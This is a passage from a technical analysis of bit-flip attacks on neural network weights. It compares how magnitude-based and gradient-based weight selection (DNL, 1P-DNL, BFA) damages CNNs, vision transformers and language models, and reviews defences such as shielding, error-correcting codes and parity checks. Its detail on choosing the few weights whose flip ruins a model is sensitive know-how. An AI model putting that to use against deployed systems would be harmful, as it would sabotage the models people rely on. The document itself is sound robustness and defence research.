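1. The channel's output hardly varies, so batch normalisation stores a tiny variance for it.
2. Batch normalisation divides by the square root of that variance, which multiplies the channel by a large number. With γ = 1 and a common safety constant of 0.00001 added to the variance, the multiplier can reach 316.
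3. Engineers usually merge the multiplier into the filter's weights before rounding. The almost useless channel can then set the scale for the whole layer.

*Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (2019) reports that MobileNetV1 loses all its accuracy when it is quantised to eight bits with one scale per layer, and that setting the dead channels to zero reduces the accuracy loss to 10%. *A Quantization-Friendly Separable Convolution for MobileNets* (2018) reports that removing batch normalisation and the activation function between the depthwise and 1 × 1 layers strengthens the signal relative to the rounding error.

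Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, fixed the problem without retraining. They rescaled channels to give the filters similar weight ranges and corrected systematic rounding errors. The eight-bit networks then came close to their original accuracy. The rescaling does not change the function the full-precision network computes, so much of MobileNet's fragility to rounding must come from how its weights are scaled.

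Unlike with rounding, rescaling a whole depthwise filter doesn't change the effect of a sign flip, but it can change whether DNL selects that filter. Equalising the ranges before running DNL would show how much of a network's apparent robustness depends on scale, and would require no training.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation separates a weight's size from its effect. Suppose the stored standard deviation of a channel is σ and its learned scale is γ. After a flip of *wᵢ*, which multiplies the input *xᵢ*, the error that leaves the normalisation step is

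$$-\frac{2\gamma\, w_i x_i}{\sigma}.$$

Multiplying the filter by ten multiplies both *wᵢ* and σ by ten, so the error doesn't change. A comparison of two weights shows how this can mislead a magnitude ranking:

| Weight | σ | γ | Error when the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

DNL would flip the 0.9 first, although flipping the 0.2 causes an error almost seven times as large. A gradient would reflect the difference because it depends on γ and σ.

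Li and colleagues showed that the training recipe strongly affects weight size in normalised networks. They trained a nine-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 or 8,192 images. The network trained on small batches seemed less sensitive to weight changes of a fixed size when trained without weight decay, but more sensitive when trained with it. Small batches mean more updates, and weight decay shrinks the weights at every update, so the small-batch network ended up with smaller weights. When they measured changes relative to each filter's length, most of the difference in sensitivity disappeared.

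Whether batch normalisation makes a network more robust is a separate matter. Hong and colleagues trained three small networks with dropout, then with both dropout and batch normalisation, and counted the weights vulnerable to a single bit flip:

| Network | Dropout only (%) | Dropout and batch normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic digit network | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| LeNet-5, for digits | 45.1 | 49.0 |
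| Basic CIFAR-10 network | 40.5 | 46.0 |

Adding batch normalisation raised the share in all three. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

Batch normalisation's effect on curvature depends on depth. In *PyHessian*, Yao and colleagues found that removing it from a 20-layer ResNet made the loss flatter, lowering the highest curvature from about 150 to 100. In a 32-layer ResNet, removing it raised the total curvature (the Hessian trace) from about 2,000 to 10,000. But the 32-layer network reached only 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, compared with 92.1% with it, so this compares a badly trained network with a well-trained one.

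AlexNet and the two SqueezeNets are the only networks in the survey without any normalisation layers, and 1P-DNL does much less damage than DNL to all three. Their mAR10 falls by 22 to 38 points when the score includes gradients. This is roughly what one would see if magnitude is a better guide without normalisation. However, including gradients also weakens the attack on several normalised networks, and three models from two families aren't enough to establish a cause.

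Batch normalisation could plausibly explain why the magnitude ranking misses critical weights in ResNet-50, but it can't explain why ResNet-50 differs from GoogLeNet, because both networks use it.

### Parallel branches

In an Inception module, damage inside one branch can't reach the other branches until the module joins their outputs. This might seem to dilute the damage, but a simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose a module has four branches with 64 channels in each layer, and compare it with an ordinary pair of layers with 256 channels each. One channel in the earlier layer is damaged, and every filter draws equally on all its inputs:

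| Design | Outputs affected | Damaged share of each output's signal power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four branches of 64 channels | 64 | 1/64 | 1 |
| One path of 256 channels | 256 | 1/256 | 1 |

The branches confine the error to fewer channels, but the error in each of those channels is larger, so the total is the same. Later layers may tolerate concentrated errors better or worse than spread-out ones.

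The branches also can't protect against damage to the stem, because every branch of the first module takes the stem's output as input, just as every path in a ResNet does. Most or all of DNL's candidate weights in Inception-v3 come before the first module, so the survey provides little evidence about how the branches respond to damage inside them.

GoogLeNet is the clearest evidence against the claim that branches protect a network. It uses the same kind of branched module as Inception-v3, but a single DNL flip ruins it. Inception-v3 fails after about three flips chosen by search, and the search can select weights in the branches. A controlled test would keep Inception-v3's stem, replace each module with a single path of equal width and retrain. Until someone does this, the claim is an inference, and the available results count against it.

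### Training for flatness

Changing only the training can show how much robustness varies within a single architecture. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this by adding a penalty on curvature to the loss. They estimated the trace of *H*, here the full Hessian, by drawing a random vector *v* of +1s and −1s and calculating *v*ᵀ*Hv*, which equals the trace on average. To keep training stable, they used only the largest curvatures, and only when these exceeded a threshold based on earlier steps.

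Like Hong and colleagues, they counted the weights vulnerable to a single bit flip. They also ran BFA until accuracy reached 0.1%.

| Network and dataset | Measurement | Standard training | With curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic digit network | Vulnerable weights | 48.3% | 38.8% |
| LeNet, digits | Vulnerable weights | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Vulnerable weights | 40.1% | 33.6% |
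| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Vulnerable weights | about 38% | about 32% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Flips needed by BFA | 13 | 31 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Flips needed by BFA | 11 | 29 |

The ResNet-50 percentages in this table follow from the published weight counts. Pranto and colleagues report 43.4% and 36.6%, which don't match those counts.

The most striking results are for BFA, where a change in training more than doubled the number of flips needed. But Pranto and colleagues do not report how much these counts varied, and their baselines are identical to the medians that Rakin and colleagues published in 2019. A single count of 29 could be chance, since counts for one ResNet-50 ranged from 2 to 30 in the rerun by Park and colleagues.

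It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from flatness. Across five networks trained on the digit task, the trace averaged 124 with standard training and 87 with the penalty, but the standard deviations were 64 and 39. Three other methods that aim for flatter or more stable solutions hardly changed the share of vulnerable weights, which stayed between 47.0% and 48.6%. Two of them, AdaHessian and SAM, didn't lower the trace on the digit task either. Since those training runs didn't produce flatter networks, their results don't rule out that flatness helps.

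Which layers become flatter also matters. In LeNet, the penalty flattened the loss mainly in the last layers and had less effect on the first two convolutional layers. DNL attacks early layers, so a network trained with this penalty might be no safer against DNL.

Pranto and colleagues say they retrained only the final layer of their ImageNet networks to save time, yet the share of vulnerable convolutional weights in ResNet-50 fell from 38.2% to 32.2%. If the convolutions really stayed the same, the improvement came from how the new final layer responds to errors from earlier layers. Whether an early weight is critical would then depend partly on the weights in the final layer.

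Veit and colleagues report a smaller effect of training. Their ResNet tolerated the deletion of a block slightly better after they used stochastic depth, which switches off random blocks during training. The improvement was mainly in the blocks that shrink the image.

The training recipe is still the most likely explanation for ResNet-50's behaviour, because the survey's checkpoint was trained with a different loss from the other ResNets. But this is an inference from one checkpoint, and the experiments with the curvature penalty and stochastic depth don't test whether that loss makes a network resist magnitude selection but fail under gradient selection.

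### A decisive experiment

An experiment that could settle the question would train every network on the same images, for the same number of steps, and with the same augmentation and weight decay. It could vary three features: residual connections or none, a 7 × 7 or a 3 × 3 stem, and ordinary or binary cross-entropy. Five training runs for each of the eight combinations would require 40 networks. About 20 layers would be sensible, because networks of that depth train well even without residual connections.

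The runs with identical settings are essential because if five copies of one design differ as much as the eight designs do, neither the architecture nor the loss explains the results. The survey's ranking of single checkpoints would then be mostly due to chance.

Researchers should flip the same number of weight signs in each network, first in the stem alone and then in the blocks alone. They would choose the weights in four ways: by magnitude, by magnitude relative to the filter's length, by 2*w*²*H* calculated from the real loss on labelled images, and by directly measuring the damage from each candidate flip. The direct measurements would show whether a network has critical weights. If the network has them but the magnitude ranking misses them, its low mAR10 under DNL reflects a failure of the ranking.

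The same procedure could compare Inception-v3's branches with a single path of equal width. Another condition should use GoogLeNet's stem, since the two Inception networks differ most where DNL selects weights.

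## Transformers and language models

Magnitude-based and gradient-based selection also differ in effect on transformers, so convolutional design does not explain the split, but which method does more damage varies by model. Flips chosen by magnitude damage the vision transformer ViT-B/16 more than flips chosen by a gradient-guided search, the reverse of the result for ResNet-50. Using gradients makes the attack much stronger on the language model Qwen3-4B. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, using gradients makes the attack weaker when it can target every layer.

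### ViT-B/16

Galil and colleagues compared DNL with two searched attacks. The table gives the percentage of accuracy lost:

| Attack | Selects flips by | ResNet-50, 5 flips | ViT-B/16, 5 flips | ViT-B/16, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | Magnitude | 40.4 | 99.3 | – |
| BFA | Search with real images | 99.7 | 30.1 | 90.9 |
| ZeBRA | Search with synthetic images | 99.7 | 5.1 | 45.8 |

Gradients can help find damaging flips in ViT-B/16, since four flips chosen by the gradient-based 1P-DNL removed 99.1% of its accuracy in the same comparison. BFA's weak results probably reflect its limited search. A search that tried every sign flip would have found DNL's first one, which removed 97.2% of accuracy by itself in the survey. BFA can miss such a flip because it tries only one candidate per layer, chosen by gradient.

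The number format may also have made BFA less effective, although the paper is unclear about whether these networks had eight-bit weights. DNL's success suggests that ViT-B/16's critical weights are among its largest, and in an eight-bit format, flipping the top bit of those weights would move them close to zero instead of negating them.

The figures for the searches are also unreliable. Another table in the paper lists the loss from ten BFA flips as 82.3% instead of 90.9%. ZeBRA relies on batch normalisation, which ViT-B/16 doesn't have, so ZeBRA must have run without part of its method. Results from the survey's other four vision transformers can't resolve this uncertainty, because DNL and 1P-DNL appear to have flipped the same weights in them.

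### Random faults in vision transformers

Vision transformers seem to tolerate some hardware errors better than ResNets, but the best comparison was of errors in calculations, not in weights. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested four vision transformers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. All six networks used eight-bit integers. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of individual multiplications and additions.

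ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy at about 3 flips per 10 billion bits. Two of the transformers, Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24, began to lose accuracy at about 9 per 10 billion, and the transformers' accuracy generally fell more gradually. ResNet-18 failed earlier even though it does less arithmetic than either of those two and therefore received fewer errors at any given rate. Within the transformers, the attention steps were much less fragile than the small two-layer networks that follow them. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the softmax function, which turns attention scores into proportions between 0 and 1 and so limits how large an error can become.

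A calculation error spoils one intermediate result for one image, whereas a damaged weight stays wrong for every image and every patch, so a network that tolerates one kind of fault may not tolerate the other. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues, 2025) tested three transformer designs by flipping random bits in their stored 32-bit weights, sparing the highest exponent bit. Swin was the most fragile of the three, although Swin-T had been one of the more tolerant networks when the errors were in calculations. The weight tests used CIFAR-10 images and the calculation tests used ImageNet, so the kind of fault may not be the only reason for the difference.

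Baradaran and colleagues also found that larger versions of each design were more vulnerable. They suggest that errors spread further in large networks, but at a fixed flip rate, ViT-Base also receives about 15 times as many flips as ViT-Tiny.

Early layers may matter less in transformers than in convolutional networks. In *ALBERTA*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023) changed single values in each layer's outputs. Faults in the final prediction layer were the most likely to change the network's answer, and the network became markedly more resilient between the third and eighth of its twelve attention blocks. However, they kept every faulty value within the layer's normal range, which excludes the extreme values that a damaged early weight can produce.

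### Three reasoning models

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Galil and colleagues attacked three such models and tested them on 50 mathematics problems from a benchmark called MATH-500. Undamaged, Qwen3-4B solved 86% of the problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B 78% and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B 94%. The table gives the number of sign flips and the share of that accuracy lost:

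| Model | Layers attacked | DNL | 1P-DNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | First five blocks | 30 flips: 2.3% | 28 flips: 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | All | 14 flips: 100% | 4 flips: 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | First five blocks | 2 flips: 100% | 1 flip: 71.8%; 4 flips: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All | 7 flips: 100% | Under 90% with up to 100 flips |
| Nemotron Nano | First five blocks | 32 flips: 100% | 17 flips: 100% |
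| Nemotron Nano | All | 87 flips: 93.2% | Under 90% with up to 100 flips |

Outside convolutional networks, the difference between choosing flips by magnitude and choosing them with gradients is clearest in the first five blocks of Qwen3-4B, because both methods were tested on the same model and layers with the same type of flip. The model lost one correct answer out of 43 after 30 flips chosen by magnitude, but had only two correct answers left after 28 flips chosen with gradients.

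But this resistance to magnitude selection disappears when DNL can choose weights from all the layers. Fourteen flips then reduce Qwen3-4B's accuracy to zero, so some of its large critical weights must lie beyond the fifth block. In ShuffleNetV2, by contrast, flipping large weights in the late layers did almost no harm.

In the other two models, both methods do worse when they can choose from all the layers, and 1P-DNL does much worse. The damaging early weights are still available, so the score must be ranking less harmful weights above them. This may be because changing a weight near the output can greatly change the sum of the logits, which 1P-DNL relies on, without changing which token scores highest.

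Small losses in this test mean little because it has only 50 problems. Each answer changes accuracy by two percentage points, and the standard error for a model that solves 78% is about six points. The starting accuracy may also have varied between runs, since a loss of 93.2% is impossible from 47 correct answers but possible from 44. Sampling error and differences in starting accuracy are far too small to explain the collapses to zero.

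Random sign flips in the first five blocks did much less harm. Qwen3-30B-A3B still solved 70% of the problems after 27 random flips. Qwen3-4B solved 80% and Nemotron Nano solved 92% after 100 flips.

### Exponent flips and text encoders

Exponent flips damage language models too severely to reveal a difference between the two selection methods. In the first five blocks, flipping the highest exponent bit of one selected weight reduced all three models' scores to zero with either method. Even in a randomly chosen weight, one such flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%.

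Galil and colleagues also tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, three text encoders trained to classify text. Averaged over budgets of 10 to 100 sign flips, the reported losses in accuracy ranged from 70% to 83%. These numbers are hard to interpret because losses this large would leave only 15% to 27% of answers right, while random guessing would get about half right on these two-choice tasks. Either the damaged encoders mostly chose the wrong answer, or the researchers calculated the loss differently. They don't report separate results for DNL and 1P-DNL, so the encoder results can't be used to compare the two.

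On one of the tasks, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, flipping ten exponent bits left all three encoders with 31.6% accuracy. This is consistent with each encoder giving the same answer every time.

### How damage to one expert spreads

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each block contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. DNL's two flips were in two different experts, so one might expect most tokens to bypass the damaged experts.

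Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts affect every token. They call these super experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144. Both of the experts that DNL damaged are on their list. The influence of a super expert spreads in several steps:

1. The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token of a text.
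2. Unusually large weights in the last layer of each super expert produce extreme values for that token. The largest outputs of the three range from 430 to 744, while no other expert exceeds 64.
3. A residual connection adds these values to the token's internal state, where they persist through nearly all the later blocks.
4. In the attention steps, later tokens then direct most of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

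When Su and colleagues removed the three experts, the first token lost about 90% of the attention it had received. If it normally receives 90% of a later token's attention, its share falls to 9%, and the share split among all the other tokens rises from 10% to 91%. This changes the mixture of information that every later token receives, whichever experts the router chooses for it.

Without the three experts, the model's score on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, and nearly all of its answers became endless repetition. With three random experts removed instead, it scored 89.0%. DNL's two flips also made the model repeat one sentence, so the mechanism is probably the same. But Su and colleagues removed whole experts, while DNL changed one weight in each of two experts, and neither measured the attention sinks after a sign flip.

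An exponent flip provides more direct evidence that the damage spreads between tokens. In one example from Galil and colleagues, the damaged expert handled only 4.14% of the tokens and none of the first several tokens of the answer, yet the answer was gibberish from the start. The expert had processed part of the question, and attention could carry the damage from there into the answer.

### Super weights

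Language models without experts can also depend on a few weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on test questions falls to the level of guessing.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). In five of them, they deleted between one and six super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified from spikes in the models' internal signals. Four of these models fell to 25–34% accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The fifth, OLMo-7B, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. In the other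 five models, they deleted the two largest weights, with no measurable effect.

A weight's importance depends on the signal it multiplies as well as its size. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but deleting Qwen's largest weights was harmless. A weight of 0.8 that multiplies a signal of 500 contributes 400 to its output, while a weight of 1.2 that multiplies a signal of 2 contributes 2.4. Curvature captures this difference, and Subramanian and colleagues link super weights to very high curvature in their theoretical analysis.

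Each way of finding weights was applied to a different set of models, so the experiment doesn't compare them fairly. The second five models may have super weights that selecting by magnitude missed, or they may have none. Looking for signal spikes in those five would show which is true.

The super weights don't depend much on the input text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages that Subramanian and colleagues tried. This may help explain why random input is often good enough for 1P-DNL.

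### Five selection methods on the same models

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took the top 64 bits chosen by each of five methods and flipped them one at a time. They used eight-bit weights and tested the damage on 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that removed at least 10% of a model's accuracy:

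| Selection method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1P-DNL | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| GDF, a method that uses real text | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| BFA's search | 4 | 45 | 5 |
| AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search | 64 | 63 | 0 |

On Llama and Mistral, adding gradients to the magnitude score clearly helps, which fits the pattern in ResNet-50 and Qwen3-4B. But the eight-bit format puts DNL at a disadvantage because a top-bit flip doesn't change large weights more than small ones, so DNL's poor results don't show that sign flips in these weights would be harmless.

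BFA has a different disadvantage, because its flips work as a combination and testing them separately can underestimate them.

Gemma-2-2B was the least vulnerable of the three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that its internal signals may be less extreme, but they didn't test this. BFA's search still found three flips that each removed at least half of Gemma's accuracy, while AttentionBreaker, by far the strongest method on the other two models, found none that removed even 10%. A model's apparent robustness can therefore depend on the selection method, even among methods that use real data.

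Wang and colleagues then flipped bits at the same positions, without searching again, in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images and each contain one of these three language models. All 64 of AttentionBreaker's flips removed at least half the accuracy of each Llama-based model, and 62 or 63 did so in each Mistral-based one. The Gemma-based models again resisted every method except BFA's search. These similarities don't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, because each vision-language model inherited both its language model's design and its trained weights. Repeating the test on a Llama-2-7B trained from a different random start would show whether the critical positions depend on the architecture or on one set of weights.

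## Experiments that protect selected weights

If a ranking identifies a network's critical weights, it should be useful for defense as well as attack. One test is to protect the top-ranked weights and then run an attack that selects weights by another method. If that attack fails, the two methods must have identified many of the same weights. Galil and colleagues tested this by protecting the weights that DNL ranks highest and attacking with BFA, which selects weights using gradients on real images. The protection worked well on ResNet-50, although flipping that network's largest weights is a weak attack.

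### Shielding large weights against a search

The table gives the percentage of accuracy lost to ten BFA flips, averaged over three runs.

| Network | No shield | About 0.001% of weights shielded | About 1% of weights shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9 | 39.1 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3 | 40.5 | 0.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 44.3 |

In the paper's text, these figures are means over one to ten flips, but their column is labeled as ten flips. The label is probably right. Elsewhere in the paper, one BFA flip lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 5.5%, so the mean drop over one to ten flips couldn't exceed 91%.

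The 39.1% for ResNet-50 is the most informative figure because it comes from protecting only about 250 of 25 million weights. A random choice of 250 would almost never include one of BFA's targets. The magnitude ranking therefore contains information about which weights matter in ResNet-50, even though perturbing the few highest-ranked weights does little harm.

These two results are compatible because an attacker with ten flips needs the most damaging weights to rank in the top ten, while a defender only needs them to be somewhere in the protected set. If a critical weight ranks 200th by magnitude, DNL never reaches it with ten flips, but a shield of 250 weights covers it. On this reading, ResNet-50's critical weights are fairly large but not the largest, and gradients help an attacker mainly by reordering the top of the ranking.

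This result doesn't fit an earlier finding by Park and colleagues that bit flips found by search tend to turn small weights into large ones. Protecting the largest weights shouldn't stop those flips. The magnitude rank of each weight that BFA chose would resolve the conflict, but Galil and colleagues don't report these ranks.

The results for the 1% shield are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which layers the shield drew on. DNL considers only the first ten layers, and the first ten convolutions on ResNet-50's main path have about 206,000 weights. If the shield was limited to those layers, a shield of 250,000 would cover all of their weights, large or small, and the result would show that early layers matter but not that large weights do. If the shield drew on the whole network, it used a different ranking from DNL's.

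It also doesn't specify whether BFA could search again among the unprotected weights. If each blocked flip still counted toward the attack's limit, the protection would look stronger than it is against an attacker who knows about it. The loss of exactly zero in ResNet-18 suggests this may have happened, because a new search over the other 99% of the weights would probably have found flips that did at least some damage.

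### Random protection

Galil and colleagues tested whether it matters which weights are protected. They took the 16 networks that 100,000 random sign flips had damaged most, protected between 1% and 20% of the weights, chosen either by magnitude or at random, and repeated the random flips. Protecting the largest weights greatly reduced the damage, even when only a small percentage was protected, while protecting a random 20% barely helped.

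Both shields block about the same number of flips, roughly 20,000 out of 100,000 at 20% coverage. The difference is in the size of the changes they prevent. The expected squared error from random sign flips is proportional to the sum of the squared weights that remain exposed, if all inputs are equally strong. For weights that follow a bell curve, the calculation gives:

| Share protected | Squared error removed, random choice | Squared error removed, largest weights |
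|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 65% |

This is good evidence that size matters for random sign flips. It is weaker evidence about chosen flips, because the experiment didn't use BFA. Protecting a random 1% of weights would be nearly useless against BFA, since it would block one flip in a hundred.

### Efficient networks are harder to shield

MobileNetV2 is the exception in the shielding test. Its first ten convolutions have only about 18,000 weights, so a shield of 30,000 could cover them all, but BFA still removed 44% of the accuracy. Its critical weights must be more numerous or more widely spread than those of the ResNets, or less closely related to magnitude.

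A newer defence has a similar problem. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, protect weights with an error-correcting code, which stores extra check bits so that a decoder can repair a limited number of errors in each group of bits. To choose what to protect, they flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time, record the drop in accuracy and protect the most fragile layers first. The table shows each network's accuracy after 500 searched flips with 10% of its weights protected.

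| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9 | 75.5 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 64.1 | 35.0 | – |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.3 | 60.9 | – |

On the two small datasets, both ResNets recover almost completely, while MobileNetV2 does not. The same architecture can also recover on one dataset and fail on another. EfficientNet-B0 stays at chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 but recovers nearly all of its original accuracy of about 63% on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18 recovers on both small datasets but fails on ImageNet. The decoder repaired every protected group there, so the remaining damage came from flips in the unprotected 90%.

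The comparison isn't quite even, because Rahaman and colleagues used a stronger code for the two efficient networks and selected individual weights in them instead of whole layers. Some of the paper's other figures also conflict. With the weaker code and 6% of bits flipped at random, ResNet-50's accuracy is 79.9% in one table and 2.6% in another. The settings differ, but the higher figure is still surprising, because at that error rate about two thirds of the groups should contain more errors than the code can repair.

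### Magnitude and gradients as shields for language models

Rahaman and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which layers to protect in the language model Qwen2-0.5B. Ten sign-bit flips chosen by AttentionBreaker's score had cut the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 45.6% to 25.8%, which is about chance. Choosing layers by magnitude protected 40% of the weights but none of the ten targets, and accuracy stayed at 25.8%. Choosing them by magnitude times gradient protected all ten targets and restored the original accuracy, even when it covered only 10% of the weights.

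The gradient score did much better in this comparison, but the test design favoured it. The magnitude score was a total for each layer, so it selected 32 large layers, while the gradient score selected 118 small ones. DNL ranks single weights and might have done better. The attack also uses gradients in its own score, which gave gradient-based protection an advantage.

Choosing weights by gradient doesn't guarantee that the targets are protected either, and a small increase in coverage can make the difference between no protection and full protection. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gradient shield missed all ten targets at 10% and 20% coverage but caught all of them at 30%, when the protected set first included the attacked layer.

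### Which representation helps against which flip

Other defences change how a computer stores the weights. Their value depends on the kind of flip:

| Defence | Top bit of an integer weight | Exponent flip | Sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight scaling | Smaller error | Smaller error, if the highest exponent bit is safe | No effect |
| Binary weights | Removes the large jump | Not applicable | Full effect |
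| Parity check, then zeroing | Error no larger than the weight | Error no larger than the weight | Error halved |
| Error-correcting code | Repaired, up to a limit | Repaired, up to a limit | Repaired, up to a limit |

**Weight scaling.** Fuengfusin and Tamukoh multiply each layer's weights by a constant *c* before storing them and divide by *c* after reading them. They suggest that this helps because the errors behave like additive noise, which the division shrinks. A more exact explanation is that, in the floating-point format, a stored weight's magnitude stays below 2 whichever other bits flip, as long as the highest exponent bit stays 0. Without scaling, a fault in a layer whose largest weight is 0.2 could therefore produce a weight nearly ten times that size. With *c* = 10, the division lowers the limit from 2 to 0.2.

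One experiment compared layers scaled to a maximum of 1 with layers scaled to a maximum just below 2. The larger scale raised ResNet-50's accuracy under random faults from 4.8% to 53.8% in FP32, and from 14.4% to 68.8% in an eight-bit format. It also removed most of the differences between architectures. In the eight-bit format, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 all kept about 95% of their original accuracy. ResNet-18 had been well ahead at the lower scale, so much of its apparent advantage came from how the experiment stored the weights.

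Scaling does not protect against a sign flip, because −*cw* divided by *c* is −*w*. Galil and colleagues confirmed that DNL does the same damage with and without scaling. However, they describe one constant for the whole network, while Fuengfusin and Tamukoh use one per layer. Separate constants give every layer the same largest stored weight, so an attacker who ranked the stored values would pick different weights, unless they could read the constants and undo the scaling.

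A binary network restricts its weights to two values of equal size and opposite sign. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (Zhezhi He and colleagues, 2020) and *RA-BNN* (Rakin and colleagues, 2021) proposed such networks as a defence against BFA. The idea is reasonable because BFA tends to enlarge small weights, and a binary weight can't grow.

A binary weight can still change sign. Galil and colleagues trained a binary ResNet-18 with the RA-BNN recipe and attacked it with DNL. The network lost 0.1% of its accuracy after one flip, 60.7% after three and 96.5% after ten. The survey's ordinary ResNet-18 lost 10.3%, 27.1% and 70.6%, so the binary network did better after one flip but worse after three and ten. This doesn't refute the earlier claims about BFA, since the attack is different. It is also unclear how DNL ranked weights that all have the same size.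 *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) adds that binary defences require full retraining and often reduce the undamaged network's accuracy.

**Parity checks.** Baradaran and colleagues replace the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, which reveals any odd number of flips, and set damaged weights to zero. This let vision transformers tolerate random fault rates up to a thousand times higher. When a weight's sign flips, setting the weight to zero does about a quarter as much damage as leaving it flipped, in the second-order approximation. Zeroing a damaged super weight would not save a language model that depends on it.

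**Error-correcting codes.** An error-correcting code can repair any kind of bit flip, but only up to a fixed number per group of weights, and an attack concentrates its flips. When Rahaman and colleagues grouped neighbouring weights in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the 500 flips found by search put up to 14 errors in one group, but the code could repair only four. Accuracy stayed at 10.1%. Using a secret key to scatter the same weights across groups left at most three errors in any group and restored accuracy to 94.9%.

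Duan and colleagues combine a code with secret rescaling and reordering of channels, and report lower attack success on ResNets, VGGs and a vision transformer. The rescaling should make DNL select the wrong weights, but an attacker could still rank the deployed weights by magnitude times gradient, a product that rescaling doesn't change.

### Verification

None of these tests can rule out a damaging flip that the attacks missed. The verification method of Zhang and colleagues can, but only for small networks. Its largest complete checks covered fully connected networks with five hidden layers of 100 units, or about 130,000 parameters. Even at that size, 54 of 360 checks exceeded the one-hour limit. ResNet-50 has nearly 200 times as many parameters.

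The method allows up to four flipped bits, all in the same parameter. The 130,000-parameter network has about 8.4 billion pairs of parameters to check, so a guarantee against flips in ten different parameters is far from feasible.

The method is still useful for choosing what to protect. It lists every parameter it couldn't prove safe, often 0.1% or less of the network, and shielding those parameters guarantees robustness on the tested inputs when a single parameter is damaged. The lists also show that critical weights aren't always in early layers. The share of vulnerable parameters was highest in the early layers of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, but in the middle layers of the small digit networks.

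### What to measure on one's own checkpoint

Engineers relying on a network's robustness should test the exact file they will deploy. Merging normalisation layers, converting to integers and fine-tuning all change the stored numbers, so earlier results may no longer apply.

The test should use several selection methods, including at least magnitude, gradients and a search on real images, and should cover the bit flips that the storage format allows. The worst result matters more than the average. The search should be repeated with different images, because the choice of images strongly affects how many flips it needs. Flipping a small share of bits in one layer at a time takes little extra work and shows where protection should start.

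If the engineer then protects some weights, they should rerun the attack using full details of the protection and let it search all the unprotected weights. They should compare the loss from this second test with the losses of other checkpoints, including a second checkpoint of the same architecture.
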